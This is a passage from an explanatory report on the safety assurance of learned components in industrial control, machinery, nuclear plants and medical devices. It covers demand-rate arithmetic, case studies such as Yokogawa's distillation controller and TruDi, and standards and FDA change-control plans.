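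Two specifications came out of safe.trAIn in 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI on railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an operational design domain for rail, with a standard list of conditions to consider. They should help a manufacturer and an assessor agree on whether, for example, a system is meant to work in fog. In *Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the standards body DIN, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) present them as a foundation for later standards. Neither specification covers how many obstacles a system may miss or what evidence would show that it meets that limit, so the first company to apply for approval will have to agree on both with its assessor.

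## Industrial control: separating the learned controller from the safety function

A chemical plant can often keep its neural network out of the safety argument, because process plants already use separate equipment to run the plant and to protect it. A driverless train, however, needs its obstacle detector, so the safety argument has to include the detector.

### The layers of a process plant

Consider a vessel that could burst if the pressure gets too high. Four layers usually stand between normal operation and a burst:

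- The *basic process control system* keeps the pressure near its target by adjusting valves. In a large plant this is usually a *distributed control system* (DCS), a network of controllers with screens for the operators.
- Alarms warn an operator when the pressure leaves its normal range, which normally leaves some minutes to correct it.
- The *safety instrumented system* has its own sensors, logic and valves, and shuts the process down at a fixed limit. The pressure shutdown in earlier examples is one of these.
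- *Relief devices*, such as spring-loaded valves, open mechanically if the pressure keeps rising.

The shutdown system has a safety integrity level (SIL), but the basic control system normally has none, because safety analysts assume that it will sometimes fail. Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, the owner can't assume that a basic control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

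This makes the first layer a good place for a learned controller. The safety case never depended on the old controller being right, so the owner doesn't have to prove that the new one is. The arrangement resembles the simplex architecture, except that the protective equipment stops the plant instead of handing it to another controller. The approved argument still holds if two conditions are met, neither of which is guaranteed: the learned controller triggers the shutdown system no more often than the old one did, and no single fault can affect both the learned controller and the shutdown system.

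### A tenfold rise with the same shutdown system

A *demand* is an occasion when the shutdown system has to act. As long as demands are fairly rare,

hazard rate = demand rate × probability that the shutdown fails on demand

Suppose the pressure reached the shutdown limit once in ten years under the old controller and reaches it once a year under the learned one.

| | Old controller | Learned controller |
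|---|---|---|
| Demands on the shutdown system | Once in 10 years | Once a year |
| Shutdown fails | 1 demand in 200 | 1 demand in 200 |
| Pressure reaches the relief valve | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200 years |
| Relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Vessel bursts | Once in 200,000 years | Once in 20,000 years |

As with the energy-saving controller described earlier, the shutdown system is unchanged, but the vessel is ten times as likely to burst. To restore the old burst rate, the shutdown system must fail no more than once in 2,000 demands, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

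More frequent tests could achieve part of this. If a single-channel shutdown system develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every T years, it fails on demand with a probability of about λT/2. One fault per century and a yearly test give 0.005, the figure in the table. Reaching 0.0005 would take a test every five weeks, and some tests require stopping the plant. SIL 3 also usually calls for redundant equipment. Preventing the extra demands is normally cheaper.

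The owner may not quickly notice that demands on the safety function have become more frequent. If the true rate has risen to once a year, there is a 37% chance that the first year passes without a demand. By the zero-failure rule, the owner would need 30 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that demands come less than once in ten years. High-pressure alarms are a better early warning because they come much more often. If they go from once a month to twice a week, the owner can find out within weeks.

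### Steadier control closer to the limit

A learned controller can increase the number of demands on the safety function even if it controls the process better than the old one. Suppose the shutdown limit is 12 bar, and the old controller held the pressure at 11 bar on average with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so the limit was five standard deviations above the average. The learned controller reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 bar, and the owner uses the improvement to run the plant at 11.28 bar, where output is higher. The limit is now 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

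The limit is now 4.5 standard deviations away. If the pressure follows a normal distribution, it is about 12 times as likely as before to be above the limit at any given moment. The owner could have gone up to 11.2 bar without increasing this risk, so the last 0.08 bar causes the whole increase. Real upsets don't follow a normal distribution so neatly, but the risk still tends to rise steeply near a limit.

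Much of the financial case for learned control comes from running plants with narrower margins. Evonik explains that operators often run separation plants with a margin that protects product quality but uses more energy, and that its model finds operating points that balance quality against energy use. Although meant to protect quality, this margin may also have kept the plant away from its shutdown limit without anyone documenting it. The simplest protection is a fixed limit in the conventional control system, which would cap the target at 11.2 bar even if the network outputs a higher value.

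### Shared sensors

A learned controller that uses readings from the safety system's own pressure sensor is exposed to common-cause failure, even if a one-way connection prevents the controller from interfering with the safety system. If the sensor drifts low, the controller raises the pressure to compensate, and the shutdown system doesn't react because it receives the same low reading. Engineers may be tempted to include this sensor because learned models often take dozens of inputs and it is probably one of the best maintained in the plant.

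If this happens once in 200 years, the pressure reaches the relief valve once in 200 years from this cause alone, which is as bad as the tenfold rise in demands. Shared valves cause a similar problem, because a valve that sticks open can both cause the upset and prevent the shutdown. A conventional controller that shares equipment with the safety function has these weaknesses too, but a plant that kept the two systems separate can easily lose that separation when its owner adds a model that needs more data.

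### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant is a reinforcement learning system from the automation company Yokogawa. It runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes the design. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had never managed this well. The companies introduced the learned controller in stages:

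1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it.
2. Engineers checked its actions, and retrained it if they couldn't explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear.
3. For six months, it only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted.
4. It then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

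Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials summed up the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

In early 2022 the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) concluded that reinforcement learning can be applied safely in a real plant. After nearly a year of tests, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura.

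This is good evidence that the controller is useful and reasonably dependable, but much weaker evidence about rare events. Four years without a problem support, with 95% confidence, only a claim that problems occur less than once every 16 months on average. The published results cover steam, quality and stability, but not how often the shutdown system had to act before and after the change. The 35-day test was also of an earlier version of the model, as Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version started in April 2022.

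The fallback could weaken over time. According to the same account, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't considered. They are now comfortable with it. But if somebody switches it off, they have to adjust the valves themselves, and each year they have less recent practice. Regular periods of manual control would help maintain that skill.

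### Newer deployments

Yokogawa has since used the same method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the companies trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. In initial results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases). Oil Review Middle East's *Yokogawa deploys autonomous control AI agents at Aramco facility* also reports that it used about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

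The companies connected the controllers to the plant's production control system to use its existing safety functions. The limits and alarms in that system help, but they belong to the first two layers, so the owner still needs the independent shutdown system. With several controllers, engineers also have to check combinations of actions, because two controllers can each stay within their limits and still upset the process together.

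Evonik Oxeno has taken a more cautious approach at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The models recommend settings, and the operator makes the final decision. In November 2026 Evonik reported using about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and cutting CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%.

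Honeywell demonstrated Experion Cognition in June 2026 as a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the system detects abnormal situations and acts on the operator's behalf to resolve them. The announcement describes the efficiency gains as potential.

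This moves AI into the second layer, where the safety analysis may depend on the operator. Suppose upsets occur once a year and operators correct nine in ten of them after an alarm, so the shutdown system gets one demand in ten years. If an AI system takes over both the control and the alarm response, a single fault could disable both layers, and every such upset would reach the shutdown system. That alone would produce the tenfold rise in the earlier example. An AI system could also respond to alarms better than a tired operator, but the owner would have to show this before claiming the same credit for the AI system.

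### How TR 5469 sorts the cases

The main international guidance on such cases is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged. The report includes an example classification that sorts each use of AI by its connection to the safety function and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The example at level C in the table comes from TR 5469, and the others are illustrations.

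| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A network that looks for signs of a sticking shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
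| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of separation and control of its behaviour | A forecast of next week's output on an isolated computer |

The technology falls into class I or II, described earlier, or into class III, for which nobody knows adequate methods. One product can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the software libraries that do a network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

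| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, training has to finish before the AI goes into use. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service.

Owners therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D. A controller that nobody can analyse has no recognised route at level C, but needs nothing beyond existing standards at level D. Separate hardware isn't enough to justify the claim, because the controller also affects the shutdown system through the process. A learned controller in the first layer should count as level C unless the owner can show that fixed limits stop it from increasing the demand rate on the shutdown system, in which case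 level D is a fair description.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three designs from a draft of TR 5469. The first has a conventional backup, the second has a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits, and the third has several AI components that vote. The paper reserves voting for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits are available. This order of preference seems right, since redundant networks tend to make the same mistakes.

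### The next standards

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. According to BSI, a joint working group of the international committees on AI and functional safety is writing the series.

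The project for the first part dates from May 2024. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The new edition of IEC 61508 is due to cover class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The IEC's draft doesn't cover class III software at all, although engineers can still apply SILs to the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. If TS 22440 comes out later, the new edition will refer developers of class II components to requirements that haven't yet been published.

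### Detecting people around machines

Some learned components must be part of the safety function because their purpose is to protect people. A factory might want a camera and a neural network to stop a robot when a person comes close. Factories already use laser scanners for this, but a scanner also stops the robot for a pallet, and a network could tell a person from a pallet.

If the scanner can stop the robot on its own and the network only slows the robot earlier, the scanner still provides the approved protection. But if the network can overrule the scanner because it has classified an object as a pallet, the network is fully part of the safety function, and one wrong classification can injure somebody. This second design is level A1, even if the supplier describes it as a way to avoid unnecessary stops.

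The targets are strict because people approach machines often. Suppose the function needs SIL 2, which allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and somebody approaches ten times an hour. If every miss is dangerous, the network may miss at most one approach in 10 million. To show this by the zero-failure rule, its developers would need 30 million independent approaches without a miss.

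Slower detection also increases the distance needed between people and the machine. Designers commonly assume that a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second. If a scanner reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.96 metres before the robot is still. Replacing the scanner with a network that waits 0.5 seconds to confirm its answer increases this to 1.6 metres, so the factory has to give up more floor space. A network that reacts to a single image avoids this wait but will probably cause more false stops.

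### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to new machines from 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six high-risk categories need an outside assessor. One category, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in, where the outside assessment covers only those systems.

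The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only models that keep learning after installation or also models whose parameters changed during training. The second reading would include almost every neural network. Intertek suggests that the term covers more than many technologists would assume.

The wording gives some support to the narrower reading. IBF Solutions quotes a requirement that the risk assessment include hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen model has no such evolution. But under that reading, a frozen network that decides whether a robot stops for a person might not need outside assessment, although its errors can be just as dangerous as those of a network that keeps learning. Until the EU settles the point, a manufacturer of such a frozen network would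 be wise to use an outside assessor anyway.

The Regulation can also affect machines already in use. Anyone who makes a substantial modification, including a purely digital one, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. A factory that adds a learned person detector to an old robot must therefore check whether the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires new protective devices or changes to the safety controls. The rules will change again by August 2028, when the Commission's additional AI requirements for machinery are due.

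### Nuclear plants

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper of non-binding principles. The regulators want scrutiny to depend on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They expect operators to keep using established safety engineering and to design the surrounding system to cope with the AI's failures. The paper doesn't rule out AI in safety functions, but it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to justify using it there.

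In practice, this favours uses outside the reactor's protection system, where the demand-rate problem is the same as in a chemical plant. A long-standing American rule, 10 CFR 50.59, addresses that problem by letting an operator change a plant without prior approval only if, among other conditions, the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of the accidents already analysed. A learned controller that made such an accident ten times as frequent would fail this test, even if the protection system were unchanged.

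## Medical devices: adding AI to a cleared product and updating it later

Many medical devices have no equivalent of the separate shutdown system that protects a chemical plant from a learned controller's mistakes. The last safeguard is usually a doctor or nurse, who may depend on the device for information that is hard to get any other way. Safety therefore depends heavily on the checks made before the device goes on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that nearly all AI devices in the United States were cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a device with one already on the market.

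### The comparison with an earlier device

Regulators call the earlier device the *predicate*. It is often the manufacturer's own previous model. The FDA's reviewers ask roughly these questions:

1. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
2. Do they use the same technology?
3. If the technology differs, does the difference raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness?
4. If it doesn't, do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

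Suppose an implanted heart monitor sends an alert whenever it detects no heartbeat for three seconds. The signal sometimes fades, so the monitor reports pauses that never happened. The manufacturer adds a neural network that reviews each alert and discards those it classes as false. The intended use is the same, and the main question is still whether the monitor finds real pauses, so the decision depends on the data. If the old monitor reported 980 of 1,000 real pauses and the new one reports 970 with a fifth as many false alerts, most doctors would probably prefer the new one.

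This comparison shows that the new monitor finds about as many pauses as one that doctors already accept, but it provides little information about the ten pauses that the network threw away. An engineer can work out from the three-second rule which pauses the old monitor will miss. The network's extra misses might all come from patients whose signals were rare in the training data, and the predicate's test plan won't include a check for this because the predicate had no training data. Performance can also decline over successive models. If each new model is allowed to find one pause in 100 fewer than its predicate, the fifth new model could find five fewer than the original predicate, even though every comparison was acceptable.

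A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), describes a real monitor of this type, Medtronic's LINQ heart monitor, which uses AI to cut false alerts. Medtronic says in its literature that the AI can misclassify real events. At least 16 reports to the FDA said the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and said no patient was harmed.

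Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often satisfy the rules by citing predicates with no AI, and that most don't have to test on patients. Everhart considers the traditional approach inadequate for AI. The criticism of these predicates as a benchmark is fair, but comparing a device with one still has some value because the FDA can ask for performance data on the new technology. The weakness is that the FDA often accepts stored data, which can't show how a surgeon will react to what the device displays.

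### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi helps surgeons operate on the sinuses by showing where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

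By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull.

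Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing in Texas. One alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI was added, and the other alleges that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but didn't design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury and that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". Reuters couldn't verify the patients' claims. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time, performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the system.

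Chance can't explain the rise in reports. Eight reports in three years would lead us to expect about 11 in the next four, and the FDA received at least 100. But the number of operations may have changed too, and the published counts don't include it. The operation numbers in this table are invented to show how much they matter:

| Operations before AI | Operations since | Reports per 1,000 before | Reports per 1,000 since |
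|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 7,000 | 1.6 | 14.3 |

In the first row the system is as safe as before, and in the last row there are nine times as many reports per operation. A new product can easily grow as fast as the one in the first row.

Reporting habits could push the count in either direction. The FDA warns that it sometimes gets several reports of one incident, that reports often lack detail, and that they can't establish blame by themselves. A new owner may report more readily than the old one, and hospitals may report earlier problems after learning of a lawsuit. But a surgeon who doesn't suspect the software may never file a report.

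It is also unclear how the AI would have caused these injuries. Most of the reports concern the position of an instrument, whereas the AI features that Acclarent described label anatomy and plan routes. A navigation system normally gets an instrument's position from tracking equipment and from aligning the patient's head with an earlier scan. An investigator would need to find out whether the 2021 software changed the tracking or the alignment. If it didn't, a wrong position suggests a fault in the older parts of the system, although a surgeon could still rely too much on a planned route that looks certain.

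### Data that could settle the case

The most useful missing figure is the number of operations performed with each software version. For every reported event, investigators would also need the version, whether the AI features were on, and the system's recorded data. They could then replay the operation with the AI on and off and see whether the displayed position or route changes. Comparing hospitals that upgraded early with those that upgraded late would help separate the effect of the software from general trends in reporting.

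Counting injuries alone would take too long to show whether the change had made the device less safe. Suppose serious injuries happened once in 5,000 operations before the change and twice in 5,000 after it. In 50,000 operations with each version, we would expect 10 injuries with the old version and 20 with the new one, a difference that chance could still plausibly produce. Position errors are much more informative, because the surgeon can touch a known landmark in any operation and compare its true position with the one on the screen. A few hundred such measurements with each version could reveal a change of a millimetre long before injury counts could.

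### Recalls and clinical evidence

In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%), counting each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance.

That last figure is a share of recall events, not of devices, and one device can account for many events. The chance that a device had any recall in its first year was only 3.4%.

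Lee and colleagues also say that 43% is about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. That comparison is shaky because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. If recalls happened at a steady rate, 10% of them would fall in the first year for devices followed for ten years, and 40% for devices followed for two and a half. The study's survival curve, which corrects for this, gives a first-recall risk of 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. So recalls of AI devices do come early, but this doesn't show that they come earlier than recalls of other devices.

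Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Public companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. They probably sell more units, which gives faults more chances to surface, and the analysis didn't adjust for sales. The recall categories are also too broad to show whether the AI was at fault. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, but that category could include faulty sensors as well as faulty neural networks. Incident reports have the same problem. Of at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list, Reuters found at least 115 that mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

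The clinical evidence for these devices is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of them. For 218, the documents stated that no such study had been done. Of the 505, only 41 had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one.

These findings are a good reason to ask for more testing before clearance. Lee and colleagues suggest prospective studies, or clearances that expire unless confirming data arrive. The findings are weaker evidence about adding AI to an existing product, because neither study compares the same product before and after it gained a learned component.

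### Planning updates in advance

The manufacturer of a device with a learned component will want to retrain that component. Under the test for software changes described earlier, a significant retraining needs a new 510(k). Since December 2022, American law has allowed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes future changes in a submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

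FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained how this works for AI devices, and FDA's edition of August 2025 keeps the same three parts. One of the guidance's examples is software for intensive care that analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms, and would write the plan as follows:

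1. The *description of modifications* lists each change and the performance it must achieve. Here, the manufacturer will retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while the share of unstable patients it detects stays close to the original. The description also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
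2. The *modification protocol* sets out the method for each change: where the data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests it must pass, and how hospitals will receive the update. It should also cover monitoring after the update and, where applicable, a way to return to the previous version.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, against the device with no changes at all.

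A table links each change to the methods that will check it.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks that the plan includes the change and that the work followed the protocol and met its limits. If so, the manufacturer records the result in its quality system and releases the update. Otherwise, it will probably need to make a new submission. Selling a significantly changed device outside the plan can make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

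The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its *indications for use*, the conditions and patients that the device is for. The guidance's invented examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Change the plan covered | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms after retraining | Predicting instability before it begins |
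| Skin lesion analysis | More phones whose cameras meet a set standard | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Better detection and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |

In the last row, the plan covers the change, but the manufacturer couldn't follow its own protocol. This strictness is one of the scheme's best features, because a company that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its model passes. An authorised plan removes that choice.

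The drawback is that no one at the FDA has to look at the results before patients depend on them. The agency doesn't intend to review such updates later either, although a later submission for the device should summarise them. That makes the quality of the first review important. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI specialists lost about 15 of them in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says the agency still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting. Even with enough staff, reviewers are judging a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to rely on the limits they agree to.

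### An update with acceptance limits

Suppose the original intensive care alarm detects 90% of episodes of instability and gives two false alarms per patient per day. The plan allows a retrained version if it clearly reduces false alarms and the data rule out a drop of more than 3 percentage points in the detection rate.

The manufacturer runs both versions on the same n recorded episodes. Let b be the number of episodes that only the new version detects, and c the number that only the original detects. Then

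change in detection = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the change. With 1,000 episodes, suppose the new version gains 30 and loses 40. It also reduces false alarms to 1.4 per patient per day.

| Test episodes | Original detects | New version detects | Change (points) | 95% range | Within the 3-point limit? |
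|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 890 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | Yes |
| 200, same proportions | 180 | 178 | −1.0 | −4.7 to +2.7 | Not shown |
| 100 of the 1,000, from patients with pacemakers | 90 | 78 | −12.0 | −19.5 to −4.5 | No |

The update passes on 1,000 episodes. It would fail on 200 with the same measured change, because the smaller test can't rule out a larger loss.

A slight improvement in detection for everyone else hid a serious loss among patients with pacemakers. A plan with only an overall limit would let the manufacturer release this version. The FDA recommends test data that represent the intended patients, but a representative sample doesn't help much unless the plan also sets limits for the groups within it. To check those limits, the manufacturer needs enough data from each group. If the two versions disagreed as often as in the full test, ruling out a 3-point loss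 in a group would take about 300 episodes from that group, even if both versions detected exactly the same number of them.

The manufacturer should always compare an updated version with the original device, as in the FDA's example. If it compared each version with the one before, small losses could add up, as they can from predicate to predicate. Similarly, the law requires a company that uses the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before the planned updates. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate, so the standard for comparison can still fall over several clearances.

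### Using a plan to add AI for the first time

The owner of a device with no AI might hope to use such a plan to add a network. The law allows plans for any type of device, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists general guidance on them among the documents the agency planned to finish that year. In an FDA webinar in January 2025, recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), someone asked almost the same question about approved software without AI. MiRa Jacobs of the FDA replied that it depends on the device and the scope of the change. Jacobs's colleague Nicholas Petrick was more doubtful, because the studies needed for the AI might be very different from those that supported the original software.

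Petrick's objection seems decisive in most cases. A plan has to set test methods and limits in advance, and a manufacturer that has never tested a network on the task has little basis for choosing them. A plan might work where the network only reproduces an existing calculation. For example, a network could replace a slow formula for estimating blood flow, and the manufacturer could require its answers to match the formula's within 2% on the same inputs. A plan is poorly suited to a network that makes a new judgement, such as recognising anatomy in a scan.

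The manufacturer also can't avoid a submission at the start, because adding a plan for later retraining to a device already on sale will probably require a new 510(k). The practical route is therefore to add the AI through an ordinary 510(k) and include the plan in the same submission. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device cleared.

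### Locked and continually learning devices

A *locked* device runs a fixed model, while a *continually learning* device updates its model as it receives new data. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the American market in December 2024 as locked, and reported that the FDA had authorised change control plans through all three of its main approval routes. Plans may also cover continual learning, but the FDA recognises that this adds complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go.

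Continual learning makes the testing problem worse, particularly if each hospital's device adapts to its own patients. Fifty hospitals would soon have 50 different models. A hospital that sees two episodes of instability a week would need almost three years to collect the 300 that a 3-point limit requires, and its model would have changed many times by then.

The device can also spoil its own training data. If the alarm sounds and a nurse gives fluids, the patient may never become unstable. Unless someone records that the treatment was given and why, the data will look like a false alarm, and the model will learn not to sound the alarm for similar patients. The simulated artificial pancreas described earlier could safely learn in use because a simple switch could turn the pump off whatever the network did. There is no such backup when an alarm fails to sound. For most devices, a locked model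 with regular, tested updates gives nearly all the benefit of continual learning, and the manufacturer knows which model each patient was exposed to. The argument about TruDi's AI would be much easier to settle if investigators had known which model was used in each operation.

### Risk management under ISO/TS 24971-2

A change control plan needs a list of what could go wrong, which manufacturers normally produce by following ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks. The software standard IEC 62304 also relies on ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks, evaluates those that remain, and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying this process to machine learning (ISO, 2026).

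For a surgical navigation system with a network that labels anatomy, the analysis might cover a patient who has had sinus surgery before, when the training scans included few such patients. The network labels a thin wall of bone in the wrong place, the planned route passes close to an artery, and the surgeon follows it. The best remedy is to change the design, for instance by having a conventional program reject any route within a set distance of the artery, provided that the program doesn't rely on the network to locate the artery. A warning when the scan looks unlike the training scans is the next best. A sentence in the manual is the weakest remedy, because a busy surgeon has to remember it.

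The hard part of this analysis is estimating likelihood, because the manufacturer may not have measured how often such patients turn up or how often the network fails on them. Guidance can ensure that someone considers likelihood, but estimating it requires test data from those patients.

The new specification doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. The FDA's change control guidance covers them but has no specific recommendations for them. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after approval (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October include a first draft of guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on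 managing AI devices throughout their life. Until that guidance is published, a manufacturer that wants to add a language model to a cleared device has to work out with its reviewers what evidence will be enough.
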